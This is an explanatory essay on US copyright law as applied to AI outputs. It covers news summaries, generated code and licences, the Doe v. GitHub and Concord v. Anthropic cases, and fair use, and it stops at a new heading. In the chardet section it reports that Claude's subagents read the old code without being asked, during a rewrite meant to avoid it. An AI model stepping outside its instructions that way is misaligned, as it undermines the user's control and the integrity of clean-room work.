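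The summary is roughly 0.2 per cent as long as the novel, judging by the word counts in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its length alone does not rule out substantial similarity, because the owner's rights cover abridgements. But a text so short can hold only the broad outline of three long storylines. It contains none of Martin's scenes as he wrote them, and in Hand's terms it is much closer to ideas than the novel is.

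Sag therefore has a strong argument about what a jury should find. He is less persuasive when he reads the opinion to mean that short summaries are "very likely infringing", because Stein held only that a jury could reasonably find this summary similar, a standard that is easy to meet.

The next ruling may not resolve the disagreement. OpenAI's brief argues that its use of the books was fair and harmed nobody, and compares the summaries to ones available free online. It does not ask Stein to hold that the summaries are dissimilar to the books. The authors' motion asks him to find that pirating their books and copying them for training was infringement, according to the Authors Guild (2026). Stein could rule on both motions without deciding how much of a plot a summary may retell.

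No US court appears to have decided, at trial or on summary judgment, whether a chatbot's text was substantially similar to a protected work. The dismissal of the *Mother Jones* claim comes closest to a decision on the merits.

### Why an output is not a derivative work of everything in the training data

Some plaintiffs have tried to avoid comparing outputs with their works. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors alleged that "every output of the OpenAI Language Models is an infringing derivative work" because OpenAI had trained the models on their books. A federal court in California rejected this argument in 2024. According to NYU's *Court Dismisses Most Claims in Authors' Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the authors had not said what any output contained or alleged that any particular output was at all similar to their books.

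The authors in *Tremblay* had cited *Range Road v. East Coast Foods*, where the plaintiffs did not have to prove substantial similarity. In that case, musicians had performed protected songs at a bar. Nobody disputed that these were the plaintiffs' songs, so there was nothing to compare, according to the order quoted in Techdirt's *As Predicted, Judge Dismisses Nearly All Of Sarah Silverman, Michael Chabon*. The *Tremblay* authors, by contrast, had not alleged that ChatGPT's outputs contained direct copies of their books.

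Judge Chhabria had rejected the same theory in *Kadrey*, as had Judge Orrick for pictures in *Andersen*. The substantial-similarity rule from *Litchfield v. Spielberg* applies to outputs as well as to models. Without that rule, a chatbot's recipe for onion soup would infringe every novel, newspaper article and manual in the training data, and each owner could sue.

Later cases concern how much a plaintiff must allege at the outset. The country singer Tony Justice sued two companies whose models generate music. In May 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed the derivative-work claim in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, the case over the Udio service, because the complaint lacked specific allegations about outputs. He gave Justice 30 days to add some, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit by musician* (2026). In *US judges stay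 true to 'substantial similarity' test*, Whitford (2026) saw the ruling as part of a continuing trend that AI companies would welcome.

The other case had the opposite result three months later. On 20 August, Judge Dennis Saylor let a similar claim against Suno proceed, although the complaint's roughly 100 examples were of outputs that resembled other people's songs, not the plaintiffs' own. Saylor thought it plausible that Suno's model had also produced outputs similar to the plaintiffs' works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. He left the plaintiffs to show such outputs after discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

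Saylor still requires the plaintiffs to find outputs similar to their own songs, so he did not adopt the theory that every output infringes. But his inference is rather generous. If music models memorize as unevenly as language models do, 100 imitations of other people's songs are weak evidence that a model also imitates a little-known singer's songs.

Under the rule in these cases, a publisher does not infringe a newspaper's copyright merely by using a model trained on the newspaper. The newspaper must identify a particular text and show what in it was copied from the newspaper.

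### Three versions of the company's article

Suppose the newspaper's article is about a flood, and that one of its sentences describes the loss of a footbridge. The company's article might repeat the sentence, paraphrase it or report only the facts:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Newspaper | The river took the footbridge at dawn, and by breakfast the village had split in two. |
| Matching words | The river took the footbridge at dawn, and by breakfast the village had split in two. |
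| Close paraphrase | The footbridge went at daybreak, and before anyone had eaten, the flood had cut the village in half. |
| Facts alone | The flood destroyed a footbridge on Tuesday, leaving part of the village cut off. |

One sentence would rarely decide a case, so assume that the company's article treats the rest of the passage in the same way.

In the version with 220 matching words, a court should easily find copying in fact. Filtering might remove 60 words that quote the fire chief and 20 from a weather agency's statement. The other 140 are the reporter's own sentences, and they match exactly. The newspaper would probably prove substantial similarity under any of the four tests, and the company would have to rely on fair use.

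Replacing a few words would not protect the company from liability. Courts have long held that infringement includes copies with "colorable alterations", meaning changes that only disguise the copying. Lemley and Cooper quote the phrase from a 1947 decision.

The close paraphrase is the hardest version to judge. Without a long exact match to prove copying, the newspaper would look for shared mistakes, odd details in the same order, or a prompt in the company's records that contains the article. It would then have to show that the company copied more than facts.

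The nearest precedent is *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese news articles, and the Second Circuit found that most of the abstracts in dispute infringed because they followed the originals so closely. It cleared the rest, which reported the facts "in a different arrangement, with a different sentence structure and different phrasing". The company's paraphrase has new phrasing but the same arrangement, so it falls between the two groups.

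Much would depend on how original the newspaper's structure was. Reporters commonly put the most important fact first or tell events in the order they happened, and nobody can own either method. But if the article opens with the footbridge, goes back to an engineer's warning in 1962, follows one family through the night and returns to the bridge at the end, that arrangement reflects a writer's choices. If the company's article follows the same arrangement paragraph by paragraph and keeps the image of the divided village, a jury could well find infringement. An editor can reduce the risk considerably by reorganising the piece around different facts, preferably including some from other sources.

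The facts-only version is very unlikely to infringe. It resembles the bullet points that Stein cleared in April 2025, and the newspaper has no copyright in the fact that a footbridge is gone. The editor should still check that the summary has not kept any striking phrases. The editor should take more care when the source is a list of recommendations, such as a critic's choice of the ten best restaurants, because the selection may itself be protected. If the source were a short story about a flood, the same summary would be a plot summary, which is more likely to infringe under Stein's October ruling.

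Facts have limited protection outside copyright. New York law recognises a claim for misappropriating "hot news", which applies when a competitor free-rides on another's time-sensitive reporting and threatens the existence of the original service. Stein dismissed this claim against OpenAI and Microsoft because the chatbots had not passed the news off as their own, since the prompts in the complaints named the articles or their publishers. A company that published a newspaper's scoop within the hour without credit could not make that argument. The newspaper would still have to prove a threat to its existence, which one article is unlikely to pose.

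## Testing generated code and its licence terms

US copyright law treats a computer program as a literary work, but a programmer has less freedom in how to write than a reporter does. Code has to run on the machine, follow the rules of the programming language and work with every other program that calls it, so two people working independently may write nearly the same ten lines. Many owners of code also let anyone copy it on certain conditions. A company that finds a match in generated code has to check whether the matching lines are protected, and then whether it is complying with the owner's licence.

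Suppose the company that published the flood article also sells a time-tracking program. One of its programmers asks a chatbot for a function that turns entries such as "2h 30m" into seconds. All 40 lines of the answer match a function in a library released under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may copy and change GPL code, but whoever distributes a program derived from it must share that program on the same terms.

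### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

The leading test for code comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1992. Altai had hired a programmer from its rival Computer Associates. He brought source code with him and used it for about 30 per cent of a new program. Once Altai's managers learned of this, they had other programmers rewrite those parts without looking at the copied code. The court held that the rewritten program did not infringe, and many other US courts have since adopted its method or a close variant:

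1. Abstraction: the court describes the plaintiff's program at several levels, from the literal lines up to its general purpose.
2. Filtration: at each level, the court removes what copyright does not protect. This includes ideas and methods, anything that efficiency or outside constraints dictate, and material in the public domain.
3. Comparison: the court looks for what remains in the defendant's program, and considers how important it is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

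At the highest level, the time-tracking function converts a written duration into seconds, which is an idea. One level down, it splits the entry, looks up each unit, resolves ambiguities and adds up the results. That outline is probably still too general to own. Most of the argument would be about the lines themselves:

| Lines | What they do | Likely result of filtration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Load other modules; name the function and its inputs | Removed: the language dictates most of this |
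| 8 | List the number of seconds in each unit | Removed: facts |
| 6 | Reject empty or negative entries | Removed: almost any such function needs these checks |
| 5 | Report errors in the form that other programs expect | Removed: compatibility dictates the form |
| 12 | Decide whether "5m" means minutes or months | The method is free, but these particular lines may be protected |
| 5 | Comments on the author's reasoning, with a joke about February | Protected |

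Whether copyright protects the 12 lines depends on the merger doctrine, which the court in *Altai* applied to code dictated by efficiency. If there are only one or two efficient ways to compare "5m" with the units around it, the code merges with the method and anyone may use it. The author's version stays protected if a competent programmer could have written the comparison in a dozen equally good ways.

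That leaves 17 lines at most. They would be less than 0.1 per cent of a 20,000-line library, so the company would call the copying trivial. The owner would answer that people choose this library because it handles ambiguous entries well. The outcome is much less certain than for the 220 words of news. The comments are the owner's best evidence because a computer ignores them, so the code's function cannot explain why they match.

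The Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) would help the company only a little. To build Android, Google copied about 11,500 lines of declarations from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned. A declaration names a task and sets out how a programmer calls it. Google wrote its own implementing code, which carries out the tasks. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the declarations, and held that copying them was fair use because programmers needed them to apply skills they already had. The decision leaves ordinary implementing code protected. In the time-tracking function, one line resembles a declaration, and nearly all the rest is implementing code.

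### What an open-source licence adds

Unlike the owner of the flood article, who had given nobody permission to reprint it, the library's owner lets anyone copy the function, so the company can do so lawfully as long as it meets the licence's conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways, the Federal Circuit held that a person who ignores such conditions can be liable for copyright infringement and not only for breach of contract.

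Open-source licences are broadly either permissive or share-alike, which programmers call copyleft. Permissive licences mainly require credit. Share-alike licences also control the terms on which the next person receives the code.

| Licence | Main duties of a company that distributes copied code |
|---|---|
| 0BSD (permissive) | None |
| MIT (permissive) | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
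| Apache 2.0 (permissive) | The same, and mark changed files and pass on any file of attribution notices |
| LGPL (weaker copyleft) | Keep the library under the LGPL with its source code, and let users swap in their own version of it |
| GPL (strong copyleft) | Release the whole derived program under the GPL, with its source code |
| AGPL (strong copyleft) | The same, and offer the source to people who use a modified version over a network |

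When a chatbot reproduces a licensed function, it usually omits the copyright and licence notice, so a company that ships the output unchanged can breach even the MIT licence. The company can easily fix this by adding the notice if it knows where the code came from. The LGPL lets a proprietary program call an LGPL library, but that permission doesn't cover pasting one of the library's functions into the company's own file.

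Licences can also conflict. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers Apache 2.0 incompatible with version 2 of the GPL but compatible with version 3. A project licensed only under version 2 therefore cannot include an Apache-licensed function, although both licences allow copying.

The company does not have to give away its time-tracking program because of 40 lines. It can replace the function or ask the owner for a separate licence. If it only runs the program on its own machines, the GPL does not require it to share the code. Under version 3, a distributor also gets its permission back if it corrects the breach within 30 days of the owner's first notice.

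### Doe v. GitHub

The main lawsuit over generated code concerns GitHub Copilot, a service that suggests code as a programmer types. It uses a model that OpenAI trained on public projects on GitHub, the largest host of open-source software. In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the attribution their licences required.

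After two rounds of dismissals, the plaintiffs had two claims left for breach of contract and one under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. It also forbids distributing copies while knowing that someone has removed this information without permission. Either act breaches the section only if the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that it would assist or hide infringement.

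In June 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claim because he thought the section required an identical copy. The programmers had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy", according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. They did have examples they called "essentially verbatim". Tigar let them appeal before the rest of the case was over, and the Authors Guild and several publishers' groups supported them. The App Association (2025), a software trade group that took neither side, argued that Congress had not intended to require identical copies.

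If a claim strictly required identical code, changing one variable name would be enough to evade it. But with no limit, any programmer who wrote something similar to an existing function might have to attach someone else's notice.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury. But the main problem, he wrote, was that on their own account Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, and does not remove notices from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a second theory, about the training inputs, because the programmers had forfeited it.

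CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that a close match can still help to prove that somebody removed a notice. CCIA is a technology trade group that had filed a brief for the defendants. The Ninth Circuit's approach differs from Judge Stein's in New York, which had required a complete or nearly complete copy.

The court's reasoning is weakest on memorization. If a model's weights contain a copy of a function and its notice, an output with only the function looks rather like a copy with the notice removed. Whether it is one may depend on whether weights contain copies at all, which is unsettled.

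A day after the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic cited the ruling against music publishers who had brought a similar claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The contract claims against GitHub and OpenAI remain in Judge Tigar's court.

The decision removes one possible claim against the company with the GPL function, but the library's owner can still sue for ordinary infringement, which is the bigger claim. The decision is also less useful to a company whose coding agent downloads a library's file, pastes part of it into the program and drops the header, because the agent started from an existing copy that carried a notice.

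### How often models reproduce code

Measured rates at which AI tools reproduce existing code range from about one suggestion in 11,000 to more than 3 per cent, largely because the researchers counted different things. GitHub (2021) studied nearly 300 employees who used an early Copilot in their daily work. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked 14 models to complete 4,187 existing Python functions from their openings. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compares ChatGPT's output with existing copyleft code. GitHub also gives a current figure in its documentation.

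| Source | What counted as a match | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, early trial | At least 60 "words" in the same order, then sorting by hand | 41 of 453,780 suggestions (0.009%) |
| GitHub, current documentation | About 150 characters, including surrounding code | Typically under 1% of suggestions |
| Xu and colleagues | Similarity above 0.6 and at least one identical comment, in a function of some length and complexity | 0 to 2.17% of functions, depending on the model |
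| *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* | Similarity above 0.70 | 1.48% of methods by mean similarity, 3.35% by maximum |

In the GitHub trial, brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, so 60 words came to about six lines. A filter found 473 suggestions with that much overlap. The researcher then discarded duplicates, repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that almost anyone would write the same way. That left 41 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks of use by one person. At that rate, a team of 20 Python programmers working 46 weeks a year would have seen about 90 a year.

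All 41 passages that Copilot recited appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot mostly recited at the start of a file, when it had little context. It once suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in the training data. Generated code is therefore less likely to match a function from an obscure library than a popular snippet, though the popular snippet's owner may be harder to trace.

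Xu and colleagues tried to define a level of similarity that coincidence could not explain. They required similar code and a shared comment, as well as a function body of more than ten lines with at least four independent paths through the code. They tested two models on functions that were in the training data and functions that were not. None of the roughly 30,000 outputs for the unseen functions met the standard. Five developers and three lawyers reviewed 33 outputs that did meet it and, on average, ruled out independent creation for 32.

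The standard misses many close matches. One output had a similarity score of 0.88 but did not meet the standard because the original had no comments and a simple structure. Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, however, since some outputs for unseen functions were almost identical to the originals. The 3.35 per cent in the ChatGPT study may therefore include coincidental matches.

The LiCoEval rates are a poor guide to everyday work. Half the functions came from files that appeared in 54 or more projects, and each prompt supplied the function's name and description. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Coding agents now write whole files, so they have many more chances to produce a match than a tool that suggests a few lines.

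In tests by Xu and colleagues, copyleft code made up over a quarter of the functions but less than 6 per cent of the matches (25 out of 435). One reason may be that some developers exclude copyleft files from training, as the makers of StarCoder2 did. When the researchers asked the models for the licence of those 25 functions, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave any correct answers, and it gave two. Programmers should not rely on a chatbot to identify the licence of its own output.

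### What filters and reference tools catch

Copilot can either block matching code or show where it came from. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the blocking option dates from June 2022 and applies to matches of 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The alternative, code referencing, lists the matching files and any licence GitHub found for them.

Either tool should recognise a 40-line function from a public GitHub project. But GitHub searches only its own public repositories and refreshes the index every few months, so it may miss a library hosted on another site or uploaded last week. In an editor, the reference tool checks only suggestions that the programmer accepts unaltered. The reference tool would not have helped the company, because its programmer pasted in code from an ordinary chatbot.

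Blocking can also fail on code that should be in the index. Xu and colleagues cite an October 2022 complaint by the programmer Tim Davis, who reported that Copilot produced large chunks of his LGPL code with the public-code filter switched on.

Not every match is a legal problem. A sample log in GitHub's documentation shows matches for FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise that replaces certain numbers with words, and one of the matching files is under GPL version 3. FizzBuzz can be written in so few sensible ways that filtration would leave little or nothing protected, whatever the licence. Another match is labelled NOASSERTION, which means that GitHub found no licence, not that the code is free to use. If the code is protected by copyright and really has no licence, nobody has permission to copy it.

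Renaming is a harder problem, because models often adapt variable names to the program they are working on. Plagiarism checkers for code handle this partly by fingerprinting. A common method, Winnowing, works as follows:

1. The program strips out comments, spaces and other inessentials.
2. It cuts the rest into short overlapping strings and converts each to a number.
3. It keeps the smallest number in each small group as a fingerprint.
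4. It compares the fingerprints of two files.

Renaming a variable changes some fingerprints but leaves others intact. Fingerprinting becomes slow when the collection holds billions of files. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar candidates and fingerprints only those. With renamed code and a collection of 100,000 snippets, the system ranked the true source about as well as Winnowing for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4 per cent better for fragments of 60 tokens or more.

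A search of the training data can find a source only if the developer discloses that data, which many do not. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that instead searches the web for a likely origin and licence. Gurioli and colleagues also left out code with added or rewritten statements, because such code may have no single source. Under *Altai*, however, a program can infringe by copying another's detailed structure even if every line is new. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against literal copying but much weaker evidence against copied structure.

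### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026 a dispute over chardet, a small Python library that guesses a text file's character encoding, raised the question of how far a rewrite can free code from its original licence. Mark Pilgrim adapted chardet from Mozilla's code in 2006, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. It has more than 130 million downloads a month. Earlier versions were under the LGPL, which Blanchard says had kept the library out of Python's standard distribution.

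Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 7.0.0 to 2 March and calls it a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite". Blanchard produced it in five days with Anthropic's Claude. Pilgrim called the relicensing "an explicit violation of the LGPL" and said that modified LGPL code must keep its licence, as quoted by robin_reala in *Original chardet author disputes maintainers' relicensing claim as LGPL violation*. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, described a wider argument over whether using a language model is a legitimate way to remove copyleft terms from code.

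Pilgrim's point about modified code is correct, but it assumes that version 7 is a modification. The evidence on that comes mostly from Blanchard, who has an obvious interest but published the full transcripts. He told Claude to start from an empty repository and not to look at the old code. The separation was imperfect:

- Claude had met chardet in training and could describe its design in detail from memory, with some errors.
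- Blanchard himself directed it to three old files, which he says were almost entirely his own work, for data and ideas.
- While adding compatibility features, Claude's subagents read a 567-line file from the previous version without his asking. The new detection engine was already finished. Blanchard traces 510 of those lines to himself and 32 to Pilgrim.

He then compared the results using JPlag, a plagiarism checker that ignores variable names. The average similarity between versions 6 and 7 was 0.04 per cent, and the maximum was 1.3 per cent. Most earlier pairs of consecutive versions had scored above 80 per cent. The old program ran many detectors in parallel, each keeping its own score, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages in sequence.

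The difference in design matters more than the percentages, because *Altai* protects structure as well as lines, and JPlag could miss a copied structure. Blanchard points out that independently written encoding detectors use many of the same techniques as version 7, which suggests that filtration would remove those techniques. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, also saw no basis for requiring that licence. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he knew of nobody who had identified protected material that survived from the earlier versions.

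Altai's programmers had never seen the code they were replacing, whereas Claude had been trained on it. This training makes copying easier to allege, but access without substantial similarity is not infringement. A "clean room", in which the people writing the new code never see the old, is good evidence of independent work, but the law does not require one. On the published evidence, Blanchard has the better argument, though no court appears to have tested it.

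Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, and chardet (2026) now lists version 7.0.0 under those terms. He reasoned that AI-generated code might have no copyright owner, in which case an author could not enforce even a requirement to keep the licence notice.

The company could use a similar method to replace its 40 lines. It would describe what the function must do, leave the matching code out of the prompt, and ask for a new version. It would then have to compare it with the library, because a model that reproduced the function once may do so again.

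### Open-source projects' rules on AI contributions

Many projects that accept code from strangers ask contributors to sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. A contributor who submits a model's output may not know whose code it resembles, and so may not know whether they have that right.

NetBSD, an operating system, adopted a rule in May 2024 that presumes code from a language model to be tainted and requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. QEMU, a hardware emulator, adopted a stricter policy in June 2025. Its maintainers decided to decline any contribution they believed to contain AI-generated code, because they did not see how a contributor could honestly certify the right to submit it.

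The Apache Software Foundation's 2023 guidance is more permissive. Contributors may submit generated code if the tool's terms allow it and any third-party material in the output comes with permission and a compatible licence. The foundation recommends tools that flag output similar to existing code. Contributors can use AI openly under this policy, but the project is still exposed to liability for copied code the tools miss. A ban avoids that problem only if contributors admit to using AI, since maintainers often cannot tell from the code.

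## Deciding whether publishing the output is fair use

If the newspaper has proved infringement over the 220 words, the company's main remaining defence is fair use. About 140 of those words are the newspaper reporter's own sentences, which the company's article repeats exactly. The company must show that its own publication of those sentences was fair.

### Why the developer's purpose does not pass to the company

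The developer's fair use defence for training depends on nobody reading the copy, so it does not protect the company. The company published the reporter's account of a flood for people who wanted to read about the flood, which is almost exactly why the newspaper published it.

In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a copy shop sold bound sets of book excerpts to university students and argued that the students used them for education. The Sixth Circuit rejected the shop's reliance on its customers' purpose because the publishers were challenging the shop's commercial sales, not the students' use. By the same reasoning, a customer, such as someone who publishes an AI model's output, should not be able to rely on its supplier's purpose.

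This separation can also help a user. If a comedian asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics and then publishes a parody, the parody may be fair use even if the provider had no defence for supplying the lyrics.

The statute lists news reporting as an example of a fair purpose, but that barely helps the company. *The Nation* was also reporting news when it printed extracts from Gerald Ford's memoirs, and it still lost. The company could have reported that a flood destroyed a footbridge without using the reporter's sentences, because anyone may report that fact.

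### What the parody case requires

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* is the leading case on borrowing a work in order to comment on it. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused, and released its version anyway. An appeals court ruled against the group, largely because the song was commercial. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1994 and went through the factors:

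1. Purpose: a parody has its own purpose if an audience can reasonably perceive that it comments on the original. A writer who borrows a famous song only to get attention, or to mock something else, needs another justification for the borrowing.
2. Nature of the work: songs are highly creative, but this counts for little because parodies nearly always copy well-known creative works.
3. Amount: a parody must take enough for people to recognise its target, which can include the most memorable part. How much more it may take depends on how far it goes on to comment on the original.
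4. Market: a parody may destroy demand by making the original look ridiculous, and copyright does not protect against that. It does protect against a substitute.

The Court sent the case back without ruling that the song was fair use. It called for evidence on whether the song harmed the market for an ordinary rap version and whether the group had repeated too much of the bass line. The parties later settled.

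Whether a use is fair also depends on its setting. The U.S. Department of Justice points out that, under *Campbell*, a parody that advertises a product gets less indulgence than one sold for its own sake, while one that schoolchildren perform a single time gets more. The Court also observed that most of the purposes listed in the statute are generally pursued for profit, so charging money does not defeat the defence.

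When a user asks a chatbot for a parody and publishes the output, the support *Campbell* gives a fair use defense depends on whether the text comments on the original work. If the output sets new words about parking fines to a famous song without commenting on the song, *Campbell* gives the defense little support.

### The same 220 words in three publications

Suppose the newspaper's flood story was 600 words long. The company might publish the matching passage in its own news article, in a review that criticizes the newspaper's reporting, or in a study showing that the model memorized the story.

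| Factor | News article | Critical review | Memorization study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Same as the newspaper's | To criticise the passage | To show how a model behaves |
| Nature of the work | Published and factual, which slightly favours the company | The same | The same |
| Amount | More than the article needed | Depends on how much the review discusses | Depends on how much the proof requires |
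| Market | Competes with the original and with paid reprints | Little substitution | Little substitution |
| Likely result | Not fair | Fair, if the review uses what it quotes | Fair |

The news article has the weakest defence. The 140 protected words are about 23 per cent of the newspaper's story, and they probably include its best writing. In *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defence from a website that had used 12 of a photographer's pictures to illustrate an article about a temporary lake in Death Valley. The website used the pictures to show the lake, which was also the photographer's purpose in taking them.

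The fourth factor covers more than the readers the newspaper loses to this one article. Courts also ask what would happen if everyone did the same, in which case the newspaper could hardly sell reprint rights at all. *The Nation*'s extract caused a more direct loss, because *Time* magazine cancelled its agreement to print part of Ford's book and withheld $12,500. But Ford's memoirs were still unpublished, which counted heavily against *The Nation* and would not count against the company.

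In the review, the company might argue that the reporter exaggerated, since the village had a second bridge and had not "split in two". It has to quote the 16-word sentence to make that point, but it would need another reason to print the other 124 words of the passage. It would have one if the review examined the whole passage line by line, but not if it just printed the passage and added "beautifully written".

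Staff can hardly publish a passage in order to criticise it if they don't know it is copied. If the chatbot put the reporter's sentences into a review and nobody noticed, readers would take them for the reviewer's own words and see no comment on them. Most accidental copying will fail on the first factor for this reason. Crediting the newspaper afterwards makes the copying more honest but does not give it a new purpose.

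The study could print the newspaper's passage beside the model's output and mark where they match. Hardly anyone would read this comparison to learn about the flood. The study could probably justify quoting all 220 words, because the length of the match is the evidence that the model memorized the story. The fair use defence would be much weaker if the researchers also put 10,000 complete articles online so that others could repeat the test. People could use that collection as a free newspaper archive, whatever its purpose. The researchers could publish their prompts and the lengths of the matches instead.

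### Claude and the lyrics to 499 songs

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court in San Jose has to consider whether a chatbot's outputs can themselves be fair use. The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers 3b lyrics suit*, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to maintain guardrails meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. Two months later, Lee refused to order anything further before trial because money could compensate for any harm.

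In March 2026 the publishers asked her to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed all 499 copyrights, and that neither its training nor Claude's outputs were fair use. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that investigators asked Claude directly for each song's lyrics and received them verbatim or nearly verbatim every time. Claude also supplied lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests.

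The publishers argue that all four factors favor them on the outputs. A person who asks for a song's words gets them, as on any lyrics website. Lyrics are highly creative, and Claude returned all or nearly all of each one. For the fourth factor, the publishers point to the existing market in which they license lyrics to Genius, Spotify and Apple Music, and to the aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, which sublicense the lyrics to Google and others.

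Unlike a claim to lost training fees, that last argument isn't circular, because websites already pay to display these lyrics, and Claude provided the same service without a licence.

The publishers also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because doing so is "against the law". His testimony is awkward for Anthropic, though a judge does not have to accept a witness's view of the law. Taken literally, his statement would also rule out fair quotation in a review.

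Anthropic answered in April with its own request for summary judgment, which compared Claude's training with the way people learn from reading, according to Konnath's *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (2026). According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic also says that it collected the lyrics along with other web text, that it has long used guardrails, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. It further argues that whoever prompts Claude makes the copy, but that argument concerns liability rather than fair use.

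None of these points gives a complete set of lyrics a new purpose, but the one about the publishers' agents does limit their evidence. The agents' requests for 499 songs show what Claude could return, not how often ordinary users asked for lyrics. The publishers reply that they need only show that harm would be likely if the practice became widespread, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). If every chatbot gave out lyrics on request, few websites would have reason to pay for them.

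The publishers' other reply is less persuasive. They argue that Anthropic had no justification for copying their lyrics because it says it had no particular need for them. MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not 'transform' copied lyrics* (2026) quotes them as adding that Anthropic "cannot argue with a straight face" that it copied "American Pie" to teach Claude to write computer code. But a model learns from the whole collection, and a developer could do without almost any single text in it, so the publishers' reasoning would mean that training on nearly any work lacks a justification.

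The publishers also say that new lyrics written by Claude dilute the market for human songs. In response, Anthropic cites Universal's March 2026 statement to investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". That statement weakens the dilution argument but has little to do with verbatim copies.

Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use and said "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case. At a second hearing later that month, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

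The publishers' motion suggests at least three categories, and the fair use question differs for each:

- Complete lyrics that a user requests. These do the same job as a licensed lyrics site, so the defence is very weak.
- Lyrics that combine copied lines with other material. The defence depends on how much Claude copied and whether the result comments on the song.
- New lyrics that copy no protected expression. These do not infringe, so they need no defence. They matter only to the argument that training harms the market.

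Mash-ups belong to the second category, and Lee's suggestion must be reconciled with a Ninth Circuit precedent that binds her. In *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), the defendants combined the pictures and verse style of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with characters from *Star Trek*. The court held that this was not fair use, because the book did not criticise Dr. Seuss and was aimed at a market he already served. The publishers cite that case and call Claude's mash-ups unlicensed remixes. A mash-up of two love songs would have a better chance of being fair use if it contrasted them to show how silly one of them is than if it merely blended them. A mash-up that kept only a phrase or two would also have a better chance, though it might not be similar enough to infringe in the first place.

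Lee does not appear to have ruled on these motions yet, and a judge's remarks at a hearing are a poor guide to the decision. If she separates the outputs into categories, the company's article will most resemble the first category, because it repeats the reporter's sentences for the same purpose they originally served.

The publishers have a second suit before Lee, over more than 20,000 songs. In November she dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) describes the narrow motions that led to this ruling. Amodei asked her to dismiss the claim that he personally infringed by torrenting, a method of sharing files, and Anthropic challenged only the claims about outputs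 and copyright information. Permission to amend usually means that a complaint lacks something the plaintiffs may be able to add, so it would be a mistake to read the dismissal as a finding that Claude's outputs were fair use.

A third suit, by the music company BMG, raises the question of which models the evidence covers. Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss the output claim for its newer models, and she is due to hear the motion on 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

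### Answers built from fetched web pages

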